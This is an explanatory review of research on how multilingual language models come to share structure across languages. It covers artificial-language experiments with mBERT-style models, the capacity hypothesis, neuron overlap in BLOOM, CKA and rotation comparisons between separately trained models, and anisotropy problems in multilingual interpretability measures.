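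For larger models, Zada and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues, which found shared multilingual concepts in the intermediate layers and language-specific features in the early and late ones. *Separating Syntax from Language* fits the later part of this pattern, since changes affected Llama 3's choice of language only at deeper layers than those where they affected its word order. The broad pattern of shared middle layers seems to hold beyond mBERT. Muller and colleagues' division into an aligning part and a replaceable part does not carry over to text generators, which need the layers that choose words in the right language.

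## What makes a multilingual model share structure

mBERT's vectors for translated sentences grow more alike through its lower and middle layers, although nothing in its training rewards this. Released models cannot show the cause, because each comes from a single training run with one mix of text, one vocabulary and one network size. Researchers have therefore trained new models, most of them small, and changed one thing at a time.

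### An English with different tokens

Any two real languages differ in vocabulary, grammar and available text. To separate these differences, *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* (K et al., 2019) introduces Fake-English, made by adding a large constant to the code number of every character in English text. Fake-English keeps the grammar, meanings and word frequencies of English but shares no characters with English or any other language in the experiments.

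In *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, Dufter and Schütze (2020) shifted whole tokens instead of characters. Their English vocabulary had 2,048 entries, so token 195 in an English sentence became token 2243 in the Fake-English copy. The network starts with unrelated random vectors for the two tokens and gets no indication that they are the same word.

They trained a miniature BERT on an easy-to-read English New Testament of about 17,000 sentences, together with its Fake-English copy. The model had as many layers as BERT-base, but its vectors had 64 numbers instead of 768, and it had one attention head per layer and about a million parameters in total. Training took less than 40 minutes, so they could repeat each experiment from five random starting points.

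They scored multilinguality with two tests. In word translation, they fed each English word to the model by itself and checked whether the most similar Fake-English vector belonged to the same word. In sentence retrieval, they did the same with sentences, averaging the token vectors of each. They ran both tests in both directions at layer 0 (the input) and layer 8, and averaged the results:

μ = (τ₀ + τ₈ + ρ₀ + ρ₈) / 4

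Here τ is the share of words that the model matched correctly, and ρ is the same share for sentences. The standard model scored 0.88 and 0.79 on words and 0.16 and 0.97 on sentences, so μ, the average of the four, was 0.70. An untrained network scored 0. Dufter and Schütze also recorded perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts hidden words. A model with a low μ and normal perplexity has learned both languages without connecting them.

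### Shared tokens and smaller links

Pires and colleagues suggested that tokens common to several languages, such as numbers and names, pull the rest of the vocabulary into a shared space. K and colleagues tested this by training BERT models on pairs of languages, with up to 1GB of Wikipedia text for each. For example, they trained one model on English and Spanish and another on Fake-English and Spanish. They then fine-tuned the first on English inference examples and the second on the same examples in Fake-English, and tested both in Spanish.

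Removing the shared tokens lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 70.9% in Spanish, from 60.1% to 59.6% in Hindi and from 66.4% to 65.7% in Russian. In named entity recognition, only Russian showed a significant loss, of 2.9 points. K and colleagues concluded that overlap plays a negligible role. But Hindi and Russian use different scripts from English and shared few tokens with it, so a large drop in accuracy was very unlikely in those two languages. Spanish is the more informative case, and its word order is close to English.

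Fake-English also keeps some links to real English. Dufter and Schütze removed three of them.

- BERT adds the same position vector to the third token of a sentence in every language. They gave Fake-English its own position vectors, and its own segment vectors as well.
- Special tokens, such as the mask and the markers at the start and end of a text, are common to all languages. They gave Fake-English its own set.
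- The random tokens that BERT's training inserts can put a Fake-English word into an English sentence. They stopped inserting them.

The table shows μ for the miniature model and, where they tested it, for a model of BERT-base's size.

| Change | Miniature model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Separate positions | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Separate special tokens | 0.66 | – |
| No random words | 0.68 | – |
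| Separate special tokens, no random words | 0.68 | – |
| Separate positions and special tokens | 0.20 | – |
| Separate positions, no random words | 0.30 | – |
| All three | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Reversed word order | 0.01 | – |

Perplexity on the training text stayed between 8 and 11 in all the miniature models, so the changes damaged the connection between the languages without harming the learning of either one.

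Dufter and Schütze call all three links, along with limited size, necessary for multilinguality. The table supports this only for positions. The miniature model still scored 0.68 with both of the other links removed, and removing them mattered mainly when the positions were also separate. The results with all three changes varied widely between starting points. Word translation at layer 0 averaged 0.18, with a standard deviation of 0.22.

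Positions probably matter because attention depends on them. If the position vectors are the same in both languages, a head that learns from English to attend to the previous position will do the same in Fake-English, so both languages pass through similar computations from the start.

### Word order and comparable text

Dufter and Schütze also reversed every Fake-English sentence, so that *The dogs near the house bark* became *bark house the near dogs The*, in Fake-English tokens. Each word kept the same neighbours, and perplexity hardly changed, but μ fell to 0.01. They suspect that words and positions conflict, because the first word of an English sentence now corresponds to the last word of its copy, whose position varies with the length of the sentence. If so, a model that encodes the distance between words instead of absolute positions might be less affected.

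They checked these results on real languages by training BERT-base models on English, German and Hindi Wikipedia text and fine-tuning them on English inference. Reversing the German pretraining text lowered German accuracy from 57% to 41% (always giving the same answer scores 33%) and left Hindi accuracy about the same. Removing the three links lowered German to 37% and Hindi to 38%, while English lost only a point. So the effects found in the miniature experiments also appear with real text and a larger network.

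K and colleagues instead shuffled words during pretraining, swapping a quarter, half or all of the possible pairs of tokens in each sentence, in both Fake-English and the other language. They left the fine-tuning examples in normal order.

| Test language | Task | Normal order | 25% of pairs | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Inference | 70.9 | 68.9 | 65.5 | 62.5 |
| Hindi | Inference | 59.6 | 51.4 | 48.3 | 43.1 |
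| Russian | Inference | 65.7 | 63.6 | 59.7 | 53.6 |
| Spanish | Named entities | 62.6 | 42.3 | 41.3 | 39.4 |
| Hindi | Named entities | 62.9 | 24.8 | 8.7 | 2.9 |
| Russian | Named entities | 54.2 | 23.6 | 16.3 | 16.3 |

The large losses do not measure transfer alone, because a model trained only on scrambled text also learns less about each language and would presumably do worse at finding names even in Fake-English. The reversal experiment is a cleaner test of transfer, since its model learned both languages just as well as before.

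Shared tokens may matter more when word order differs. In *When is BERT Multilingual?*, Deshpande, Talukdar and Narasimhan (2021) made artificial versions of English, French, Arabic and Hindi and trained on about 100 million tokens per language, hundreds of times as much text as Dufter and Schütze. When only the script changed, transfer to the new version was about as good as fine-tuning on it directly. When the word order changed too, the lack of shared tokens lowered part-of-speech scores by more than 40 points. This explains why K and colleagues found that shared tokens had so little effect in Spanish, where similar word order was enough to connect it with English without them.

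Deshpande and colleagues also found that transfer was better when the input vectors of corresponding tokens matched more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.94 for natural language inference. Like Muller and colleagues' correlations, this result does not show that alignment causes better transfer.

The content of the training text also matters. In Dufter and Schütze's standard setting, every Fake-English sentence had an English counterpart in the training data. When they gave each language a different half of the New Testament, μ fell from 0.70 to 0.25, even with twice as many passes through the text. These models also predicted words less well, so the smaller amount of text may account for some of the drop. Deshpande and colleagues found that using different kinds of sources for two languages, instead of Wikipedia for both, lowered named entity recognition scores by 17 points. mBERT's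 Wikipedias cover many of the same subjects in the same style, which may be one reason its languages align.

### Depth and attention heads

To test how architecture affects transfer, K and colleagues trained models on Fake-English and Russian, fine-tuned them on inference in Fake-English, and measured how far accuracy dropped in Russian. A smaller drop means better transfer. They first varied the number of layers while holding the models at roughly 135 million parameters, which made the deeper models narrower.

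| Layers | Fake-English | Russian | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.6 | 45.0 | 21.6 |
| 2 | 73.7 | 55.7 | 18.0 |
| 6 | 78.3 | 63.1 | 15.2 |
| 12 | 79.0 | 65.7 | 13.3 |
| 24 | 78.9 | 67.6 | 11.3 |

Most of this improvement accompanied better performance on the task in Fake-English. From 12 to 24 layers, however, only the Russian score rose, which suggests that depth also helps transfer directly, though the difference is just two points. Dufter and Schütze cite a finding by Conneau and colleagues that the languages must share the parameters of the top layers, whereas Muller and colleagues had found mBERT's alignment mainly in the lower ones.

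The number of attention heads made little difference to the gap, which was 14.2 points with one head per layer, 13.3 with 12 and 14.0 with 24, with no clear trend in between. A model with one head per layer cannot divide grammatical relations among specialised heads as mBERT does. The heads that find subjects in several languages may therefore result from shared structure, but they are unlikely to be necessary for it.

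The model shared only limited structure between languages. When K and colleagues put one sentence of each inference example in Fake-English and the other in Spanish, accuracy fell to between 58% and 61%, compared with 70.9% when both were in Spanish. They suggest that the model solves the task partly by matching words between the two sentences. If so, it matched words much less reliably across languages than within one.

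### Does limited capacity force sharing?

Dufter and Schütze proposed that multilingual models share structure because they have a limited number of parameters. A small network can predict more words correctly if it uses the same weights for whatever the languages have in common, which requires giving corresponding words similar vectors. A network with far more parameters than it needs can learn each language separately, so under this hypothesis, enlarging a network without changing its training text should make it less multilingual.

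The large model had 88 million parameters, far more than the New Testament requires. As predicted, μ fell from 0.70 to 0.58. With separate position vectors, it fell from 0.30 to 0.01. With all three links removed, it was 0.00, even after training for two and a half times as long.

Several details weaken this evidence. The large model used a learning rate one twentieth that of the miniature one, so size was not the only difference. Without other changes, the large model retrieved sentences at least as well as the miniature one (0.27 against 0.16 at layer 0, and 0.97 for both at layer 8) and did worse only on isolated words. Most of its multilinguality also appeared after it had begun to overfit, when its predictions were improving on the training text but getting worse on new text. Under the hypothesis, a network with that much spare capacity should have had no need to start sharing structure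 then.

K and colleagues' experiments point the other way. They kept 12 layers with 12 heads each and changed only the width.

| Parameters (millions) | Fake-English | Russian | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 65.5 | 46.6 | 18.9 |
| 11.8 | 71.3 | 56.3 | 15.0 |
| 29.7 | 76.6 | 61.4 | 15.2 |
| 132.8 | 79.0 | 65.7 | 13.3 |
| 283.1 | 79.6 | 65.4 | 14.2 |

The smallest model had the largest gap, whereas it should have had the smallest if scarcity produced sharing. The two studies are still compatible if surplus capacity does harm only when a model can come close to memorising its text. K and colleagues used about 1GB per language, which even their largest model could not memorise. On that reading, though, the hypothesis explains little about mBERT. Dufter and Schütze think mBERT may be too small for its 104 Wikipedias and expect surplus capacity to be rare in practice.

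Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, provide another test, with GPT-2-type text generators and copies of English like Fake-English. They measured sharing by token efficiency,

efficiency = tokens a single-language model would need / tokens the multilingual model saw

where both counts refer to one language and the two models reach the same perplexity in it. A value of 2 means that the other languages were worth as much as doubling the text. With two copies of English in equal shares, the efficiency was only 0.89, so each copy slightly harmed the other. With ten equal copies it was about 1.7. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that ten languages strained the network's capacity and forced it to share, as the hypothesis predicts.

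The low result for two equal copies does not necessarily contradict the 0.70 that Dufter and Schütze measured with parallel text. Schäfer and colleagues put each passage into only one of the copies, and Dufter and Schütze's score without parallel text was also low, at 0.25.

Imbalance also helped. When one copy supplied 90% of the text, the efficiency for the other rose to 2.08, and the vectors of corresponding tokens became more similar (a cosine of 0.28, compared with 0.02 for equal shares). The rarer copy benefited less in the model with 85 million parameters than in those with 11 million and 303 million. The capacity hypothesis is consistent with the benefit in the smallest model but not in the largest.

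mBERT's training was also unbalanced, with English in the lead, but the effect was much weaker for real languages. When French made up 10% of the text and English 90%, the efficiency for French was 1.05 with separate vocabularies and 1.27 with a merged one, and it fell below 1 with longer training. Schäfer and colleagues found no sign that imbalance brought English and French vectors closer together.

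### Neurons that become shared during training

The capacity hypothesis also implies that a model first learns each language separately, while it has room, and merges them later. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) looked for this order in checkpoints saved during the training of BLOOM, a family of multilingual text generators. They used the versions with 560 million and 7.1 billion parameters, and also trained a smaller model on 16 languages.

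They chose 200 concepts, such as *earthquake* and *joy*, collected English sentences with and without each one, and machine-translated the sentences into the other languages. They then used average precision to score every neuron (here, a unit in the small network inside each layer) for each concept. A neuron scores close to 1 for *earthquake* if sentences about earthquakes activate it more strongly than nearly all other sentences do. They compared the 500 highest-scoring neurons for a concept in two languages to measure how far the model used the same neurons for both.

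Early in the training of the 560-million-parameter model, the scores in different languages were only weakly related. By step 400,000 they were much more strongly related, and two languages shared, on average, about a sixth of their top 500 neurons. Two random lists from a network of this size would share almost none. The overlap developed mainly in layers 10 to 17 of 24. Over the same period, a classifier became less able to identify the language from the model's vectors, especially in the first layer, where accuracy fell to 57%.

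Riemenschneider and Frank also had the model generate text from an empty prompt while they held the 500 best neurons for a concept in Spanish at their typical values for that concept. With the *earthquake* neurons held this way, the model at training step 10,000 wrote mostly Spanish text about earthquakes. At step 400,000, it wrote English sentences such as "Strong earthquakes occurred in Japan on Saturday."

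The change means the neurons no longer carried Spanish along with the concept, though the concept may not be equally available in every language. English was the largest language in BLOOM's training data, so the model may default to English when nothing indicates another language. Neurons chosen from Swahili text never led the model to write Swahili.

Riemenschneider and Frank interpret the shift as compression under limited capacity. The order of events fits this interpretation and matches the late rise in multilinguality that Dufter and Schütze observed. But Riemenschneider and Frank did not test whether limited capacity caused the shift, which would require training models of different sizes on the same text and comparing how much structure each shares across languages. The 7.1-billion-parameter model had more than 12 times as many parameters as the smaller model and followed the same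 trends. This adds no support for the capacity explanation, but it does not refute it, since both models learned from far more text than they could store.

### Relations that identify a word

A year later, *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2026) questioned a step in the capacity argument. Two languages might use the same weights without giving corresponding words similar vectors. That similarity could depend instead on whether the training data determine which word corresponds to which.

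To test this, they replaced language with arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 112, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock, so that 5 + 108 = 0. A one-layer transformer learned the same sums in two "languages" with entirely separate tokens. If it learns only addition, the correspondence between the languages remains open. Doubling every number turns 3 + 4 = 7 into 6 + 8 = 14, which is also correct. Adding 1 to the numbers in a sum and 2 to the answers gives 4 + 5 = 9. In general, the relabelings

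σ(x) = kx + δ for the numbers being added, τ(x) = kx + 2δ for the answers

preserve every sum for any δ and any k except 0. That allows 113 × 112 = 12,656 ways to match the two languages, and no answer keeps its identity in all of them.

Subtraction removes part of this freedom because the δ terms cancel, leaving τ(x) = kx, which always maps 0 to 0. Training the model to choose the larger of two numbers, together with addition, removes the rest. Doubling, for example, turns 60 and 50 into 7 and 100, which reverses their order. Subtraction should therefore align only the zeros of the two languages, while adding the "larger number" task should align all the numbers.

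Riemenschneider and Frank trained 20 successful models for each combination of tasks and compared the average vectors of corresponding answers. They also tested transfer by training a classifier in one language to detect whether an answer was 0, or whether it was 1, and applying it to the other language. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Tasks learned | Identifiable answers | Similarity of zeros | Similarity of other numbers | Transfer, "is it 0?" | Transfer, "is it 1?" |
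|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | None | 0.05 | 0.02 | 49% | 49% |
| Addition, learned twice | None | −0.08 | 0.00 | 49% | 55% |
| Subtraction | 0 | 0.91 | −0.02 | 85% | 49% |
| Addition and subtraction | 0 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 81% | 52% |
| Addition and larger number | All | 0.88 | 0.84 | 78% | 77% |

The results closely follow the prediction. Yet the model used nearly the same few directions of the vector space for both languages, even when it learned only addition. When Riemenschneider and Frank removed the directions estimated from one language, accuracy in the other fell by 99 percentage points. Removing directions estimated from a separately trained model had almost no effect. The model therefore used common directions for both languages but placed different numbers along them.

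Capacity alone cannot explain why some networks aligned their numbers and others did not, because all the networks had the same size. Addition and subtraction together also make two tasks, yet they aligned only zero, so the difference cannot be explained just by a second task leaving less room and forcing more sharing. Limited capacity might still explain why the languages used the same directions in every condition, but the study did not vary the width of the network, so this remains untested.

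The results match the theory less closely than they appear to in the table. Even on the "larger number" task, the model's output for one language gave the right number in the other language's tokens only 12.5% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance. It took 72 training runs to get 20 models that passed the accuracy threshold on this task, compared with only 20 runs for addition, so the models that passed may not be typical.

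Architecture can remove ambiguity too. Riemenschneider and Frank retrained the addition models so that each language used the same number vectors in sums and answers. This rules out the δ shift and makes zero identifiable. In 35 of 40 tests, zero then usually matched zero, compared with 1 of 40 before. mBERT also uses the same token vectors for input and output, although nobody has shown that this contributes to its alignment.

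Natural language contains far more relations than addition does. The word *dogs* is used with *bark*, *owners* and *chase cats*, and few other words could replace it in all of these relations. K and colleagues removed almost all relations between words by replacing the Spanish, Hindi or Russian text with random words drawn at their normal frequencies. Accuracy on natural language inference after transfer fell to between 34% and 36%, about the level of guessing.

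Relations between words are not always enough, however. In reversed Fake-English, the same words still occur together, and a person who suspected the reversal could use these co-occurrences to match the two vocabularies, but Dufter and Schütze's model failed to. The relations probably have to appear in a form that the same weights can process in both languages, which would explain why word order and shared positions had such large effects.

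## Whether separately trained models converge

The artificial-language experiments always trained one model on several languages at once, so they could not show how similar the representations of two languages would be if separate models learned them. If a model trained only on French and another trained only on English arrange translated sentences similarly, joint training cannot explain all the structure that mBERT shares between languages.

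A comparison of two separately trained models has to use the positions of sentences relative to one another within each model, because the models' vectors are not directly comparable. Each model starts from its own random weights, so the first of the 768 numbers in a French model's vector has no connection with the first number in an English model's vector.

### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Muller and colleagues used to compare languages within mBERT, is one such comparison. The rows of a matrix X hold one model's vectors for n sentences, and the rows of Y hold the other model's vectors for their translations. After subtracting the mean of each column,

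CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. There is an equivalent and more intuitive description. Each model gives a table of dot products between all pairs of its own sentences, and CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables. It is 1 if they are proportional.

In the following invented example, the vectors have two numbers and the columns already average zero.

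| Sentence | English model | French, turned and doubled | The same, with A and B exchanged | French, one axis stretched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | (0, 4) | (−2, −2) | (2, 0) |
| B | (−1, 1) | (−2, −2) | (0, 4) | (−1, 3) |
| C | (−1, −1) | (2, −2) | (2, −2) | (−1, −3) |
| CKA with English | | 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

For the first French model, the entries of YᵀX are 0, −4, 12 and 0, and their squares add up to 160. The two norms in the denominator are √40 and √640, whose product is also 160, so CKA is 1. Rotating or reflecting all the vectors, or multiplying them by the same number, does not change CKA. Adding the same vector to every sentence doesn't change it either, because centring removes the addition, so CKA cannot detect the constant offset between two languages in mBERT. Stretching the vectors along one axis does change CKA, as the last column shows.

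Swapping A and B matches two of the three sentences with the wrong translations, but the CKA score is still 0.70. Chance agreement is much lower with a thousand sentences than with three, but it doesn't disappear, so a CKA score needs a baseline.

### Bilingual models with fewer shared parts

In *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019) first removed shared parts from bilingual models, then compared models that shared nothing.

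Each bilingual model had eight layers and was trained on Wikipedia text in English and either French, Russian or Chinese. To remove shared tokens, Wu and colleagues built a separate vocabulary for each language and added a language label to every entry. In other versions, each language had its own input vectors, its own lower layers, or both. They fine-tuned each model on English and tested it in the other language. The table gives accuracy for natural language inference, where guessing scores about 33%, and labelled attachment scores for parsing.

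| What the languages did not share | Inference, French | Inference, Chinese | Parsing, French | Parsing, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 73.6 | 68.3 | 73.2 | 28.8 |
| Tokens | 72.1 | 67.7 | 72.3 | 27.4 |
| Input vectors | 72.7 | 60.8 | 71.7 | 27.5 |
| Layers 1–3 | 72.4 | 63.1 | 69.7 | 26.4 |
| Input vectors and layers 1–3 | 69.2 | 56.4 | 68.2 | 23.9 |
| Layers 1–6 | 61.9 | 37.4 | 61.7 | 12.0 |
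| Input vectors and layers 1–6 | 51.6 | 34.4 | 50.9 | 1.5 |

Shared tokens contributed little, as K and colleagues also found, though adding more of them helped, especially in Chinese. When Wu and colleagues replaced some training words with dictionary translations, accuracy on Chinese natural language inference rose to 72.1%. Taking the non-English text from the web instead of Wikipedia lowered average scores by 1.4 points in inference and 2.5 in parsing, but by 6.2 in named entity recognition.

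French transfer remained good even when the languages had separate input vectors and separate layers 1 to 3. Transfer collapsed only when the languages shared nothing but layers 7 and 8. Wu and colleagues describe the result in the last row as random, which is true of Chinese inference but not of French. Some of the collapse may also come from fine-tuning, during which they froze the language-specific layers. The models in the last two rows could adjust only two layers to the task, so they may have learned it less well in English too.

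Sharing the upper layers may cause the lower layers to align languages. Even when each language has its own lower layers, these train together with the shared layers above them, so each set can learn to produce vectors that the shared layers can use. This would reconcile the importance of the upper layers with Muller and colleagues' evidence that mBERT aligns languages in its lower layers.

### Rotating one BERT onto another

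Wu and colleagues trained separate BERT models for English, French, German, Russian and Chinese. They then looked for a rotation W that maps one model's vectors X to another's vectors Y for the same content, with one item per column. The Procrustes method finds the matrix W that minimises ‖WX − Y‖ among all matrices that preserve lengths and angles. The solution is W = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of YXᵀ.

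A rotation cannot stretch or bend the space, so it works well only if the two models already arrange their items similarly. Rotation worked for single words. Translations found using the rotated input vectors were slightly better than those found using fastText, a standard collection of word vectors, when the vocabularies were the same size. Word vectors averaged over many contexts did worse than fastText, though higher layers did better than lower ones.

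In a harder test, Wu and colleagues tried to transfer a task between models. They trained a parser on top of the frozen first few layers of the English BERT. They then ran Chinese sentences through the same number of layers of the Chinese BERT, rotated the resulting representations into the English space and gave them to the English parser. They repeated this for the other languages and for named entity recognition. Transfer worked fairly well, and best from the middle layers, but it was worse than with a bilingual model except for parsing between English and French. The deficit was larger for named entity recognition than for parsing, which suggests that syntax is easier to align by a rotation than knowledge of names.

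Wu and colleagues needed translations, in the form of 10,000 parallel sentences, to fit the rotations between the two single-language models, whereas a bilingual model aligns its languages without any. The single-language models arrange their representations similarly, but nothing in them indicates which rotation matches one to the other.

### Similarity with and without joint training

Wu and colleagues used CKA to compare English with French, German, Russian, Chinese and a second "English", consisting of English sentences translated into French and back. They trained the model for this second English on the same text as the first but started it from different random weights, so the pair shows how much two models differ for reasons other than language. For each pair, they compared two separate models, the two languages within one bilingual model, and an English model with a random network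 for the other language.

Similarity was only slightly lower for the separately trained models than for the bilingual models, and far enough above that of the random networks to explain why the rotations worked. In both the separate and bilingual models, similarity was highest in the first few layers, whereas in mBERT it peaked at layer 5.

The bilingual models had a smaller advantage for more distant languages. Joint training made English and French representations more alike but did little for English and Chinese, where there was more to gain. This fits the structural probe results, in which Chinese shared less of mBERT's syntactic subspace than the European languages did.

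A random network is a weak baseline, however, because any two trained language models may share features that it lacks, such as a strong response to punctuation or sentence length. The successful transfer of parsers is better evidence that the models share grammatical structure, since a parser cannot work from sentence length.

### New word vectors for an English model

In *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019) tested whether layers trained on English alone can process another language.

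1. Train a BERT model on English.
2. Freeze its layers, replace the English token vectors with random ones for a second language, and train only these on text in that language.
3. Put the English token vectors back, freeze them, and fine-tune the layers on an English task.
4. Swap in the second language's token vectors and test the model in that language.

The languages share no vocabulary except for special markers such as the mask, and the model never trains on both at once. On natural language inference, averaged over 15 languages, the basic method scored 67.8%, and a bilingual BERT with the same separate vocabularies scored 71.1%. Learning separate position vectors for each language raised the basic method's score to 69.1%, probably because word order differs. Adding random noise to the input vectors during fine-tuning, to prepare the layers for unfamiliar ones, raised it to 70.0%. On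 recognising paraphrases, the best version came within 0.6 points of the bilingual model.

Artetxe and colleagues conclude that single-language models learn abstractions that carry over to other languages. In another comparison that supports this, they aligned ordinary word vectors of two languages, then trained an English BERT on top of them. This scored only 60.1%, so aligned word vectors are not enough. The token vectors did much better when trained through the English layers, which forced them into a form those layers could process.

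The experiment shows that the computations in the English layers are general enough to predict French words, which is a different kind of convergence from the one CKA measures. It does not show that a French model trained alone would arrive at the English arrangement, because the French vectors adapted to the English layers. The evidence also comes from a single run per model, except for Greek, Thai and Swahili, where training sometimes failed and Artetxe and colleagues kept the best of three attempts.

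In their experiments, a model trained on 15 languages averaged 65.0% with a vocabulary of 32,000 entries and 70.5% with 200,000. Bilingual models with a joint vocabulary of 32,000 averaged 70.4%. With the larger vocabulary, then, covering 15 languages instead of two made almost no difference to the average on this task.

Later experiments found limits to the method. *Cross-Lingual Language Model Meta-Pretraining* (2021) reports that a model built on frozen single-language layers beat a standard multilingual model on three of five tasks, but that updating all the parameters worked better still. *Embedding structure matters* (2023) applied the method to XLM-R and got a much worse model than the original. The paper suggests that XLM-R keeps different languages, or at least different scripts, in different regions of its vector space, so new vectors that start in one random cloud never reach the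 region that the frozen layers are adapted to. Rust and colleagues had more success retraining mBERT's token vectors, so not every multilingual model has this problem.

### Nine languages and nine separate text generators

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, repeated the comparison with newer models and a better baseline. They used the Goldfish models, small text generators each trained on one language. The nine languages were English, French, German, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese, which gives 36 pairs. The main versions were trained on about 1,000 MB of text. At most 0.1% of the lines in the eight non-English training collections were in English, so stray English text is unlikely to explain the results.

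The baseline used the same sentence vectors but paired them with the wrong translations. Averaged over the 36 pairs and four collections of translated sentences, last-layer CKA was 0.76 with correct translations and 0.18 with shuffled ones. The sentence vectors gave more weight to later tokens, whose representations draw on more of the sentence in a left-to-right model. CKA was lower for single words, at 0.36 with correct translations and 0.03 with shuffled ones.

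Models of syntactically similar languages were more alike (a rank correlation of −0.64 between CKA and syntactic distance), as were models that predicted their language well. CKA also rose at every step as the training text grew from 5 MB to 10, 100 and 1,000 MB. The models grew from 39 to 125 million parameters between 10 and 100 MB but stayed the same size in the other two steps, so more text seems to be enough to raise CKA.

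All the Goldfish models follow one design, which could make them more alike. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared five models from different research groups, one each for English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. CKA averaged 0.71 over the ten pairs, compared with 0.18 for shuffled sentences. The pairs ranged from 0.61 for Polish and Chinese to 0.84 for English and Portuguese.

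A sentence and its translation tend to agree in length, punctuation, numbers and names as well as in meaning, and shuffling the pairs breaks all of these links. Zhou and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that the gap between correct and shuffled pairs isolates the meaning of the sentences. Shuffling only among sentences of similar length would be a stricter test. The word-level gap is smaller and less exposed to this problem.

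### Moving a fact from an English model to a German one

Like Wu and colleagues, they then fitted rotations, using about 4,000 translated sentences per pair of Goldfish models. After rotation, the nearest vector among the remaining sentences was the correct translation's 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without it. More flexible maps, which could also stretch or bend the space, came closer to the target vectors on average but matched fewer sentences to their translations (81.4% and 80.9%).

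A causal experiment tested whether a second model can use the rotated vectors. The English model reads *The capital of France is*, and the researchers save its vectors at the position of *France* in every layer. The German model reads *Die Hauptstadt von Japan ist* ("the capital of Japan is"). The researchers replace its vectors at the position of *Japan*, from a chosen layer to the top, with the rotated English ones. The transfer counts as a success if this raises the probability that the German model gives to *Paris*. The 30 countries give 870 such combinations.

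| Vectors placed in the German model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Its own vectors for the other country | 98% |
| Rotated English vectors | 85% |
| Random vectors with the same mean and spread as the English ones | about 50% |

The rotated vectors also did better than chance in French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese, with rates from 66% to 85% across all five languages. English vectors without the rotation did worse than chance. The rotation had been fitted on whole sentences, not on country names or capitals, so these results are strong evidence that it connects content that both models use.

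The success rate is less impressive than it sounds, though. Zhou and colleagues write that the swap "flips the prediction", but they count a swap as successful whenever the probability of *Paris* rises, even if *Tokio* remains the more likely answer. They also chose the best starting layer for each language. With a fixed one, the rate for German was 79.7%. The rotated vectors beat the random ones for all seven kinds of facts, such as the author of a work or the continent of a country, but three of the seven sets were too small for a clear result.

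### Vectors that crowd into a few directions

The main objection to the CKA results is that similarity scores can reflect general properties of the vectors instead of shared content. One such property is anisotropy, the tendency of a model's vectors to crowd into a few directions. In one form, all the vectors share a large component. For example, (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998 even though their second components are opposite. In the other form, most of the variation between vectors lies along a few directions, as in FlauBERT's last layer, where about ten dimensions dominate.

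Subtracting the mean removes an offset shared by all the representations, but it doesn't remove the effect of a direction with unusually large variance. If one direction has ten times the standard deviation of the others in both models, its variance is 100 times as large, and it can contribute up to 10,000 times as much to the CKA numerator as any other direction. Two models that agree on that direction can therefore score close to 1 while disagreeing on the rest.

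Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, tested the reliability of four measures of sharing. They applied the measures to 21 text generators from five families, with 125 million to 14 billion parameters, and compared ten languages within each model. They also fine-tuned every model on five English tasks and averaged its scores in the other languages. A good measure should be higher for models that transfer better.

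- CKA was averaged over layers and language pairs.
- Average neuron correlation (ANC) checks, for each of a vector's numbers, whether it rises and falls together on sentences and their translations.
- Mixture dominance keeps only the directions that hold 98% of the variance, fits one cloud (a Gaussian distribution) per language, and counts the tokens that fit another language's cloud better than their own.
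- Interlingual local overlap (ILO) looks at each token's five nearest neighbours. It combines the share of tokens with neighbours from at least three other languages and the share of other languages that appear among the neighbours at all.

The table shows one model from each family and, in the last row, the rank correlation with transfer over all 21.

| Model | CKA | ANC | Mixture dominance | ILO | Transfer score |
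|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B (mostly English) | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Correlation with transfer | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.90 | |

CKA hardly separated the models, with scores between 0.58 and 0.73. OPT, which was trained on little text in other languages, was not far below Qwen3. Holmström and colleagues attribute this to the component that all the vectors share. But their formula subtracts the mean first, so a few directions with very large variance are a more likely cause.

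Mixture dominance failed in two opposite ways. XGLM transferred much better than OPT but scored just as low, because its variation is spread over thousands of directions, where its representations of different languages stay apart. In Qwen3, SmolLM3 and the BLOOM models with at least 1.1 billion parameters, two directions held 98% of the variance in the highest-scoring layer, so the method ignored all the others. A classifier could not identify the language from those two directions but was right 96% to 99% of the time using the ignored ones. The high scores for these models therefore come from directions that contain almost no information about language.

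ANC predicted transfer well across model families but did not predict which models within a family transfer better. Only ILO did both. Its success may be partly circular, since transfer also depends on languages lying close together. The sample is also small, with 21 models from five families.

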